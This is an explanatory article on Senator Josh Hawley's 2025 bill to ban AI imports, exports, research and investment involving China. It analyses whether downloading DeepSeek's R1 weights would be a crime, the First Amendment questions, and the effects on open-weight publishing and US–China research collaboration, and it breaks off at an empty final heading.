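# Senator Hawley's 2025 bill to separate US and Chinese AI, and the case made against it by defenders of open models

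## What the bill says and how it came about

Josh Hawley, a Republican U.S. senator from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025 (S.321) on January 29, 2025. The bill would ban importing Chinese AI technology into the United States, exporting AI technology to China, doing AI research with Chinese institutions, and investing in certain Chinese companies that work on AI. Congress has not passed it. The bill drew wide attention, mostly because critics read the import ban as making it a crime to download a free Chinese AI model.

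People who download an AI model get a file of weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The best-known American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, and a model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. The difference affects both price and privacy. A company's app sends what users type to the company's computers, but they need not send the developer anything if they run downloaded weights on a private machine.

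### From DeepSeek-R1 to the bill

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1. It published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and offered R1 through a free chatbot app. A week later the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most AI models, lost more than a sixth of their value in a day. DeepSeek claimed to have matched American products at much lower cost, and investors began to doubt how much the American companies needed to spend.

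Congress had no settled view of DeepSeek's open model. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, calling the model "good news" because American companies could build on it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, saw security concerns but doubted that anyone could reverse its spread. The story ran on January 29, the day Hawley introduced a bill aimed at stopping American companies from building on Chinese AI.

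In the press release *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would end up being used against the United States, and that the country should cut China off from "American ingenuity." The release also described DeepSeek as "data-harvesting." These reasons fit the bans on exports, research and investment well enough, and they fit DeepSeek's app, which collects what its users type. They fit the model's weights less well, because an American who downloads the free file and runs it at home pays DeepSeek nothing and need not give it any data.

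Hawley was uneasy about open weights before DeepSeek, and at first his concern had nothing to do with China. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, let approved researchers download a model called LLaMA, and within days someone had put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a U.S. Senate letter (2023). They were worried about fraud, malware and sexual deepfakes. They argued that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but cannot recall a model it has released. They also acknowledged that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. They asked Meta nine sets of questions and did not propose a ban. Even so, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington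 think tank, called the letter "a threat made to open source" in an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Five days after introducing the bill, Hawley explained DeepSeek differently. On February 3, he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Lutnick was already sympathetic. At a confirmation hearing on the day the bill was introduced, he said Chinese firms should "stop using our tools to compete with us," according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). In their U.S. Senate letter (2025), the senators wrote that "DeepSeek is an export control failure." By their account, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Nvidia could still sell a modified chip,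 the H800, that fell outside the limits. They wrote that chipmakers lobbied to delay the correction for more than a year and Chinese companies stocked up, while brokers in Singapore and elsewhere smuggled in the stronger H100.

The senators asked Lutnick for four things:

- a stronger version of the AI Diffusion Rule, a new regulation on chip exports worldwide
- limits on the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still selling to China for running models already trained
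- rules that would make American sellers check who their customers are
- a place for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which controlled US items may not go without a license

The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) called the letter a "populist appeal," and the senators did direct most of their anger at Nvidia and its lobbyists. They argued for better chip controls and did not ask to keep Chinese models out of the United States. By their own account, many of DeepSeek's chips were legal to sell at the time, so the failure lay partly in how officials had written the rule. Hawley's bill goes much further than the letter, though he has not always pressed hard for chip controls. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales in July 2025, he said the decision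 was "not my favorite thing," according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

### The four bans

Section 3(a) bans the import into the United States of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. The ban applies to every person, American or foreign, and takes effect 180 days after the bill becomes law. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, which roughly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Civil penalties don't require that knowledge. The section has no exception for research, personal use or free material. It requires the Commerce Department to write regulations within 90 days and mentions licenses in passing, so officials might be able to permit some imports, but the bill sets no standard for deciding which ones.

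The export ban, section 3(b), has the same start date and covers the same persons and states of mind. It forbids the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of AI technology or intellectual property to or within China. Those terms come from the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 US law on exports of sensitive goods and technology. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, an American firm exports a chip when it ships the chip to Shanghai. A dealer in Singapore who sends it on to Shanghai reexports it, and a Shanghai firm that passes it to a neighboring firm makes an in-country transfer. Exporting also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The bill does not specify whether an engineer in California who shows code to a Chinese colleague there has exported it "to" China. The borrowed definitions also cover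 only items "subject to controls" under the 2018 law, and the bill does not specify whether its own ban has the same limit.

Section 4, the research ban, binds a smaller group, "United States persons." These are citizens, permanent residents, American companies, universities and research institutions, and anyone they control. They may not intentionally conduct AI research or development in China, or for, on behalf of or in collaboration with an "entity of concern." They also may not work with a Chinese national who works for such an entity. A second clause forbids transferring information about AI research to or from China or any of these parties, so receiving it can also be an offense.

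The bill defines an "entity of concern" by its ties to China, regardless of its conduct. The term covers every university, laboratory and company organized under Chinese law; companies with their headquarters, main place of business or main stock listing in China; and the bodies of the Chinese state, the Communist Party and the army. "Intentionally" is also easier for a prosecutor to prove than "willfully," since it ordinarily means that the person meant to do the act, whether or not they knew that the law forbade it. Section 4 has no start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law, possibly well before the Attorney General, who has no deadline, had issued the regulations meant to enforce it.

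Section 5, the investment ban, also applies to United States persons. Starting one year after enactment, it would bar them from knowingly holding or managing an interest in certain Chinese entities, or lending to them. Because the ban covers holding an interest, investors would have to sell what they already own. An "interest" includes indirect stakes and derivatives, so the ban could apply to funds as well as direct shareholders.

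But the entity must meet two conditions. It must do AI research or make products that incorporate AI, and it must also assist China's "military-civil fusion" strategy (the Communist Party's effort to put civilian technology and expertise to military use), help develop surveillance capabilities, or be "implicated in human rights abuses." Hawley's press release leaves out the second condition and describes a ban on investing in "Chinese AI development" generally. Under the bill, Americans could still invest in a Chinese company that uses AI to sort parcels and has no such ties. Investors may struggle to tell which companies are covered, because the bill provides for no list of forbidden companies and "implicated" is a vague basis for a criminal penalty. The release overstates the scope of the investment ban, but it understates who is bound by the bill. It mentions only companies under both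 the research and investment bans, while the text covers individuals too.

### The penalties

Each of the three sections has its own penalties. The bill applies the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act to imports and exports, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls. It applies those of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, to investment, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023) section for that law. The bill sets its own penalties for violating the research ban.

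| | Import and export bans | Research ban | Investment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Up to 20 years, if willful | None | Up to 20 years, if willful |
| Fine | Up to $1 million, if willful | Up to $1 million for an individual, $100 million for an organization | Up to $1 million, if willful |
| Civil penalty | Up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; no willfulness needed | A further fine of up to $1 million or $100 million, punitive damages, and triple the government's losses and legal costs | Up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; no willfulness needed |
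| Other consequences | Loss of export licenses and of the right to export controlled items | Forfeiture of federal licenses, contracts, grants and benefits; five years without federal financial assistance; risk of deportation for noncitizens | None in the borrowed provisions |

The two smaller civil penalties have risen with inflation to $374,474 for export controls and $377,700 for the emergency powers law, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. These 2025 amounts still apply. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2026), explained that a government shutdown had left officials without the price data needed for a new adjustment.

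The deportation risk comes from a short clause that would add the research offense to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies," for which the government can deport even a permanent resident. The list includes murder and drug trafficking, but the research offense carries no prison term. Permanent residents count as United States persons under the research ban, so a Chinese-born scientist with a green card and a co-author in Beijing would risk deportation on top of the penalties a citizen would face.

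Several accounts of the bill confuse these penalty schemes. Futurism reported that people who import Chinese technology could face 20 years in prison, with fines of up to $100 million for companies. The prison term is correct for willful violations, but the $100 million fine applies to the research ban. A company convicted of illegal importing faces a criminal fine of at most $1 million, though the civil penalty could be higher on a large deal because it can reach twice the value of the transaction. *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, wrongly applies the $100 million maximum to every part of the bill and does not mention prison. It also gives the wrong date of introduction, February 4, omits the second condition of the investment ban, and quotes a definition of AI that does not appear in the bill.

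### Definitions and drafting errors

The bill's definition of AI is broader than the one the law firm made up. It starts from a definition in a 2018 defense law, adds seven descriptions of its own, and ends with a catch-all for any automated system, software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions," collect data, or interact with people in some other way. The catch-all would cover spreadsheets, tax calculators and digital thermostats, since they all aid decisions.

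The catch-all seems to come from the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its wording closely follows the Blueprint's definition of "automated system", which JD Supra quotes. The Blueprint was voluntary guidance on protecting the public. The White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* says that a system also had to have the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Hawley's bill omits this second condition and uses the broad wording to define crimes.

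The import and export bans also cover any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Technology includes information, as well as chips, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made for AI. Intellectual property includes any work under copyright. Since developers train models on books, the wording of the import ban covers a novel written in Beijing. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such a case, but importers can't tell from the text where the ban stops, and the Commerce Department would have to set the limit in its regulations.

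The drafting is careless in smaller ways too. The list of chips includes a "tenor processing unit," evidently meaning the tensor processing unit, a type of chip that Google designed for AI. The error is harmless because the next item covers any other processor made for AI. Section 2 also contains two faulty cross-references, which a court would probably overlook. It cites section 3 for the definition of "artificial intelligence," which is in section 4, and the section it cites for "Chinese entity of concern" defines only "entity of concern."

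A gap that could matter more is that the definition of China as including Hong Kong and Macau appears only in the research chapter and applies only to "this chapter." The import and export bans have no equivalent, so a company that bought AI software from a Hong Kong developer could not tell from the text whether it had broken the law.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has not advanced, so nobody has had to resolve these problems. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) shows one Republican sponsor, no amendments, and no action after the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day of introduction. AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors. Warren, who signed the chip letter within the week,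 is not among the bill's supporters. Futurism reported early on that the Senate had "tabled" the bill, which in American usage means voting to set it aside, but the record contains no such vote.

The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Hawley could introduce it again, but Republicans will then be in the minority. Hawley's attention has also shifted. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) reported that in mid-November he urged fellow Republicans to use their last six weeks in control of the Senate to pass several measures, including a pause on building data centers.

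## Would downloading DeepSeek's weights be a crime?

The bill got its reputation from a 404 Media headline, *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The article reported that someone who "knowingly downloads" a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in jail, a $1 million fine, or both. Other outlets repeated the claim, and some exaggerated it. Neowin's *EFF responds to Republican bill that could jail citizens for downloading DeepSeek* and CoinGeek applied the penalties to people who merely use Chinese models. TechSpot and Futurism applied the research ban's $100 million fine to imports.

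Ben Brooks, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used to work for the model developer Stability AI. He wrote in a 2025 opinion article for The Hill, *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall, Congress builds a Great Paywall*, that the bill "appears to prohibit simply downloading Chinese technology or intellectual property," so that American developers could not even study DeepSeek's models. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, told 404 Media that the bill carried "potentially ruinous penalties for AI researchers and users alike." Fabbri reports in *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes Jail For Downloading Chinese AI Models* that Bankston also warned that an accidental download could bring a civil penalty. Kit Walsh, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, focused more on developers than downloaders, and feared for open development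 outside "the proprietary systems of the Big Tech incumbents."

To imprison someone for downloading R1, prosecutors would have to prove that the weights are AI technology or intellectual property, that they come from China, that downloading them is importing them, and that the person acted willfully. R1 plainly comes from China, and the definition of technology is probably wide enough for weights. Whether a download is an import is less clear. Most casual users would also lack the guilty knowledge needed to prove willfulness, though they could still owe a civil penalty.

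### Are weights Chinese technology?

The bill's text on the U.S. Congress website never mentions weights. It defines technology to include any software, component or tool developed "to function artificial intelligence," a phrase that is ungrammatical but clear enough. A defendant could argue that weights are data, not software, because they are a long list of numbers that does nothing until a separate program loads it. A court would probably reject this argument because weights are still a component, and the most essential one in the model.

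Prosecutors would have more trouble with the words "intellectual property." Copyright protects what people write, and an automated process sets a model's weights, so it is unsettled whether anyone can hold a copyright in them. DeepSeek also cannot claim a trade secret in a file it gives away. But the ban covers technology or intellectual property, so the government needs to show only that the weights are one or the other.

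Models developed partly in each country are a bigger problem. DeepSeek made some smaller versions of R1 by training Llama, Meta's American model, on R1's outputs. Since DeepSeek did that work in China, the ban probably covers the result. But an American company could also download R1 and retrain it in California, and the bill has no rule for how much Chinese work makes a model Chinese. Customs officials often ask where a product last underwent a "substantial transformation," but the bill doesn't adopt that test. Even with a rule, the facts might be hard to establish. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, pointed out that government and industry still struggle to trace where the parts of a program come from, despite a 2021 mandate for lists of software components.

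### Is a download an import?

The bill borrows definitions of "export," "reexport" and "in-country transfer," but leaves "importation" undefined. In ordinary speech, importing something means bringing it in from abroad, and people do talk of importing data. Courts have been more careful in interpreting related terms.

*ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2015, was about dental aligners. ClearCorrect's American company scanned patients' teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate worked out how each tooth should move and sent back digital models over the internet, which the American company used to print physical models and mold the aligners. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the International Trade Commission, the agency that blocks unfair imports, ordered ClearCorrect to stop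 importing the files. The appeals court reversed the order by two votes to one. The Tariff Act of 1930 gives the commission power over the importation of "articles," and the majority held that articles are "material things."

The majority relied on old dictionaries and on how the Tariff Act is enforced. Officials seize goods and turn them away at ports, and they can't do either to a transmission. Judge O'Malley, who agreed with the result, added that if Congress had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet, it would surely have said so expressly.

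A defendant would cite this case, but it would help less than it seems to. The judges were interpreting "articles," a word the import ban doesn't use, and did not decide what "importation" means. The bill bans importing "technology or intellectual property," and its definitions include software, trade secrets and cloud-computing services, though a cloud service can't be physically shipped. The bill also punishes people instead of stopping goods at ports, so the court's practical objection mostly doesn't apply.

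The defendant does have better arguments. The export ban uses the same definitions, so their coverage of software and cloud services would still matter there if the import ban applied only to physical goods. Hawley also borrowed a definition of exporting that covers releases of source code, but no similar definition of importing. O'Malley's point about clear language is even stronger in a criminal case, where courts are supposed to resolve serious doubt about a law's meaning in the defendant's favor.

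Sanctions law supports the government's reading. The current text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has an exemption that protects "the importation from any country" of informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission." Congress has therefore used "importation" for things sent electronically, but it added words to make this clear, and Hawley's bill has no such words.

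That exemption would not itself protect someone who downloaded R1. The court in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc* described it as a limit on the president's authority under the 1977 law, and the import ban would be a separate act of Congress. This is one reason a statute matters. In 2020 President Trump used the 1977 law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and courts blocked his prohibitions for exceeding that authority, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts. A president who used the same law against DeepSeek's weights could expect a similar challenge. Government lawyers could respond that weights are not expressive, since a rule on data transfers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, limits the term in its title to "expressive material."

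The import ban is more naturally read as covering a download from a foreign server, so Brooks's "appears to prohibit" is about right. The Commerce Department could define "import" in its regulations, but that might not settle the question, because since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

### What the user would have to know

The bill requires a person to act "willfully" before facing prison, not "knowingly," as 404 Media wrote. Anyone who clicks on a file labeled DeepSeek-R1 downloads it knowingly, but they do so willfully only if they also know that they are breaking the law. They don't need to know which law. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that it was enough for a man who sold guns without a license to know that his conduct was unlawful.

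So a student who had never heard of the ban should not go to prison for downloading R1, but a developer who had read about it and disguised their location to reach a Chinese server would be at real risk of prison. Pleading ignorance would get harder over time, especially if download sites posted warnings.

Ignorance is no defense to the civil penalty, as Bankston warns, because the text applies the penalty to any "person who violates" the ban. The maximum is $374,474 or twice the price, whichever is greater, so for a free file it would be $374,474. The penalty applies to each violation. DeepSeek splits R1's weights into more than a hundred files, and the bill doesn't specify whether downloading them all is one violation or many. The Commerce Department could seek much less than the maximum, or ignore hobbyists altogether, but the bill doesn't require it to do either.

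### Six ways of using a Chinese model

Section 3(a) bans importation but not possession or use, so a person's liability depends on where the file comes from and when it arrived. The critics' published comments instead treat downloading as a single act. The table assumes that the person is an American, that the import ban has taken effect, and that an internet transfer from abroad counts as an import.

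| What the person does | Likely ban | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights from DeepSeek's own server in China | Import ban; perhaps also the research ban | 20 years and $1 million if willful; a civil penalty of $374,474 even if not; research penalties could be added |
| Downloads the same file from a server in the United States | Probably none for the user; import ban for whoever brought the file in after day 180 | Probably none for the user; the import penalties for the importer |
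| Installs DeepSeek's phone app and chats with it | Import ban; on a literal reading, the export ban too | The same prison term, fine and civil penalty for each ban |
| Uses the model through an American cloud service | None for the customer; import ban for the provider if it fetched the weights after day 180 | None for the customer; for the company, a $1 million fine if willful and the civil penalty |
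| Keeps running a copy downloaded before day 180 | None | None |
| Downloads an American derivative model from a US server | Probably none for the user; import ban for the developer if it fetched the Chinese original after day 180 | Probably none for the user; the import penalties for the developer |

Many real downloads belong in the second row. DeepSeek publishes its weights on Hugging Face, an American model-hosting site. If a copy is already on a server in Virginia, someone in Ohio who downloads it brings nothing into the country. The import happened when the file first reached an American server, which for R1 was in January 2025. Read this way, the bill would stop only later imports. R1, which prompted the bill, could circulate inside the United States indefinitely, and the ban would mainly affect DeepSeek's next model. The user could still be liable for helping or conspiring with the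 importer, but prosecutors would struggle to show that someone helped with an import that was already over.

Users rarely know which server sends them a file, though, and large hosting companies may keep copies in several countries. The ban depends on where a model was developed, so importing a copy from Frankfurt would be as illegal as importing one from Hangzhou. A user could import a model without realizing it and owe the civil penalty.

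Using the phone app could violate the bill even if Apple sends the app from an American server, because the model runs on DeepSeek's computers and the bill's definition of technology includes cloud services. Each conversation arguably imports a Chinese service. Read literally, the bill might also cover what the user types. An email or a short story is a copyrighted work that DeepSeek could train a model on, so sending it could count as exporting intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI. It is hard to imagine a prosecutor bringing that case.

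Tech.co's *No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet* (2025) suggested instead that typing a basic prompt might breach the research ban, because it could help DeepSeek improve its chatbot. That is less convincing, because the bill defines research as "systematic study" and development as "creative and systematic work." Asking for a chicken recipe doesn't meet either definition.

When someone uses a model through a cloud service, the provider takes the legal risk. Microsoft put R1 on its Azure cloud within days of the model's release, and customers who use it there exchange data with an American company. Microsoft could keep offering that copy after day 180, but it would need permission to bring in a new Chinese model.

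People who already had a copy could keep using it, contrary to what Neowin and CoinGeek implied. But someone who took a laptop with R1 on it to Toronto and flew home would be importing the model again, this time on a physical object. The *ClearCorrect* judges distinguished internet transmissions from data on a disk or thumb drive, so the government might have an easier case against this traveler than against someone who downloaded the model from Hangzhou.

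Whether downloading a derivative model would be a crime depends on the same facts about timing and location, and also on whether the model counts as Chinese. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. An American who downloads this model from an American server probably imports nothing, even if the model is Chinese. If the server is abroad, the user has to know whether the retraining made the model American, and the bill gives no way to tell.

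### Could the research ban apply as well?

The research ban forbids Americans to "intentionally transfer" information relating to AI research "directly to or from" China or an entity of concern. DeepSeek is organized under Chinese law, so it is an entity of concern. Its technical report on R1 is plainly information relating to AI research. The weights probably are too, since they are the main result of that research and other developers study them.

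Someone who downloads the weights or a paper from DeepSeek's own server starts a transfer directly from an entity of concern. A defendant could argue that "transfer" means handing something over and that a reader only receives it, but the word "from" makes that argument difficult. People who get the material elsewhere have a better defense in the word "directly". The scientific journal *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September 2025, and an American who reads it there gets it from a British publisher. The defense is less certain for a file on Hugging Face, since DeepSeek uploads the file but an American company delivers it.

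This ban is in some ways worse for a downloader than the import ban. It would apply 180 days earlier, and a person could violate it without knowing the act was illegal. For a university scientist who depends on federal grants, losing them is a much more realistic threat than 20 years in prison.

### The First Amendment

Brooks expected "a robust First Amendment challenge" if the bill became law, and Bankston warned of the bill's implications for online speech. DeepSeek could not bring a challenge on its own behalf, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want its models could bring one, and their best precedent is a case about a Chinese magazine.

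In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office detained a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law because people might be afraid to ask the government for such material. Hawley's bill is harsher in one respect, since it would not let people receive Chinese AI models even on request.

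The comparison works only if model weights count as speech, as a magazine does. In the 1990s EFF fought export controls on encryption software, and courts accepted that computer code can be speech. EFF made the same argument about AI models in 2026, when the Trump administration put export controls on new models from the American company Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further, writing that "AI tools are speech" because they represent their developers' views and choices. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was more cautious, telling CNBC in July 2026 that banning China's open models "could enter into first amendment speech issues," as quoted by Slashdot.

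Weights are harder to defend as speech than encryption code is. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code, but nobody wrote R1's weights number by number, and nobody can simply read them. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. Still, people run a language model mainly to get text, so it is more like a publication than a DVD-unlocking program is.

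The government's best reply is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided three days before DeepSeek released R1. Congress had told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The justices accepted that the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. They also deferred to Congress's prediction that China might misuse the data, without requiring proof that it had.

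Government lawyers could similarly argue that the import ban depends on where a model comes from, not on what it outputs, and that Congress is entitled to worry about a foreign adversary's technology. This is a good argument for banning DeepSeek's app, which does collect Americans' data.

Protecting users' data is a poor argument for banning weights, because people can run them without sending DeepSeek anything. The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. The government would have to find another reason, perhaps hidden flaws in Chinese models or the danger of depending on them, but the bill contains no findings about either. R1 avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but if officials defended the ban as protection from Chinese propaganda, they would be objecting to what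 the model says, and courts apply a much stricter test to laws of that kind.

The bill's breadth would hurt it even under the easier test. The TikTok law did not regulate the app's users, imposed only civil penalties on companies, and let the app continue under new owners. Congress passed it after years of failed negotiations between officials and the company. Hawley's bill would cover nearly every AI product made in China, expose individual users to prison, and give a Chinese developer no way to comply. Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about whether the TikTok law was content-neutral, and this bill would be much harder to defend. A court could well uphold the import ban for DeepSeek's app and strike it down for weights that Americans run at home.

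## What it would mean for publishing models, sharing code and joint research

The bill's import ban would limit what Americans may take from China, and its export ban would hold American developers responsible when people in China obtain their work. In his article for The Hill, Brooks argued that the export ban would end American open-weight releases, because a developer who posts weights publicly cannot check who downloads them, and someone in China surely will. TechInformed (2025) quoted a blunter version of this argument, that the bill "would actually kill open-source."

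### Publishing an American model

Brooks is right about the downloads. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers had widely adopted American open models. Across the main families of open models, use kept growing in China after it leveled off in the United States. Chinese academics use American models too. WIRED analyzed 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found Meta's Llama in 106 Chinese papers, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*.

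It is less certain that the American developer has then exported anything, but the bill's wording favors Brooks. The export ban has no exception for published material. Its definition of "export," borrowed from the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, covers "transmission of the item out of the United States" in any manner, which describes a download from Virginia to Shenzhen. The developer could reply that the hosting company or the person in Shenzhen did the exporting. But the bill also punishes anyone who "aids and abets," and the willfulness requirement would do little to protect a company that knew about the ban. Civil penalties could also add up quickly, since people in China might download a popular model thousands of times.

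A developer could block Chinese internet addresses, but users can disguise their location, and anyone who has the file can pass it on. It could also vet applicants, as Meta did with LLaMA, but that model leaked within days. Gupta and Reddie point out that start-ups and academics may not be able to afford these controls. A model that people need permission to download is also not really open-weight.

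Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, existing export controls do not apply to technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. The rule also covers sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it. The exceptions are some encryption software and files that a machine can use to make a gun. The Code's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) also exempts results that researchers intend to publish. A developer is therefore currently safer publishing to everyone than sharing with a chosen few, and the bill would make publishing to everyone the riskier choice.

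These exclusions might still protect open releases if a court decided that the export ban has the same limits as the 2018 law. The ban would then still cover chips and unpublished weights, but developers could keep publishing. Gupta and Reddie do not consider this reading. It is reasonable, but companies would take a risk by relying on it, because the exclusions are regulations, which the department can change, and the bill has its own, much broader definition of technology. A court might well decide that Congress meant to replace the old limits. Many companies would probably stop publishing until the question was settled, so Brooks's forecast is plausible even if his reading of the law is wrong.

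Universities would also appeal to NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which President Reagan issued when officials worried about Soviet spies in American laboratories. Under this directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible," and the government should classify whatever it needs to control. Gupta and Reddie warn that the bill would overturn this "safe harbor." The bill would depart from the policy, but the directive could not stop it, because NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research and allows restrictions that Congress puts in a statute. Congress has overridden the policy before. According to COGR, an association of research universities, lawmakers removed all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction because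 of security concerns.

### Code that both countries write

Gupta and Reddie also studied the shared software that most AI products use. They counted the lines of code that selected American, Chinese and European organizations added or removed each day in several projects. These included PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks; NumPy, which handles numerical calculations; and vLLM, which runs trained language models efficiently, all of which contain Chinese contributions.

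Line counts can't show how much American AI would suffer without Chinese contributors, since ten lines in the core of a program can matter more than a thousand at its edges. But they do show that the import ban would affect American companies that have never used a Chinese model. Later counts also show a large Chinese share of contributions. Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025) reported that about 33% of vLLM's contributors were in China, as were 52% of contributors to SGLang, a rival program. Chen and Jiang's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* covered a wider range of open-source language-model projects. Among developers with known locations, Americans made 37.4% of the contributions and Chinese developers 18.7%.

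American companies could keep any code they had before the import ban took effect, but a later update containing new code from China could count as a new import. The research ban might also apply. An American who designs a new feature with an engineer at Alibaba is probably doing "development" with an entity of concern, though someone who accepts a one-line bug fix probably isn't. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects would have to find out where each contributor lives and works, often from only a username.

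Gupta and Reddie fear that the two countries will end up with separate tools. They say the engineering effort that went into MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, could have improved a shared library. But the split is far from complete. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* lists a Huawei vice president as a speaker at a PyTorch conference in September 2026, on using PyTorch with Huawei's own chips.

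### How much joint research is there?

In the best-known figures from Gupta and Reddie's article, 19% of American AI publications had a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones had an American co-author. The percentages differ because China publishes more papers. The same joint papers are counted in both percentages, so if there were 1,000 of them, Americans would have written about 5,300 papers in total and Chinese researchers 10,000. Gupta and Reddie took the difference to suggest that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse, but it isn't evidence of that. It does mean that a ban would disrupt a larger share of American work than of Chinese work.

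They also wrote that joint papers make up over 10% of all AI publications in top venues. That figure must come from a different set of papers than the example above, where joint papers are 7% of the two countries' combined output and would be an even smaller share of the world's.

The evidence does not clearly support the claim by the bill's opponents that collaboration is increasing. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reported more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, the most for any pair of countries. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.4 million publications, describe a "strategic bifurcation" since 2022, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports their finding that the partnership peaked in 2019. ASPI, an Australian security think tank, found the same peak across 74 technologies in *US and Chinese tech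 research is decoupling*. WIRED counted 141 joint NeurIPS papers by American and Chinese labs in 2025, up from 134 the year before, but their share of the conference's papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the conference grew faster.

Politics is only part of the reason for the decline in China's international co-authorship. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The share fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, a gap that is hard to explain by security policy and easier to explain by the growth of science inside China. Even so, China remains the United States' leading partner in AI research, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

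### Three cases under the research ban

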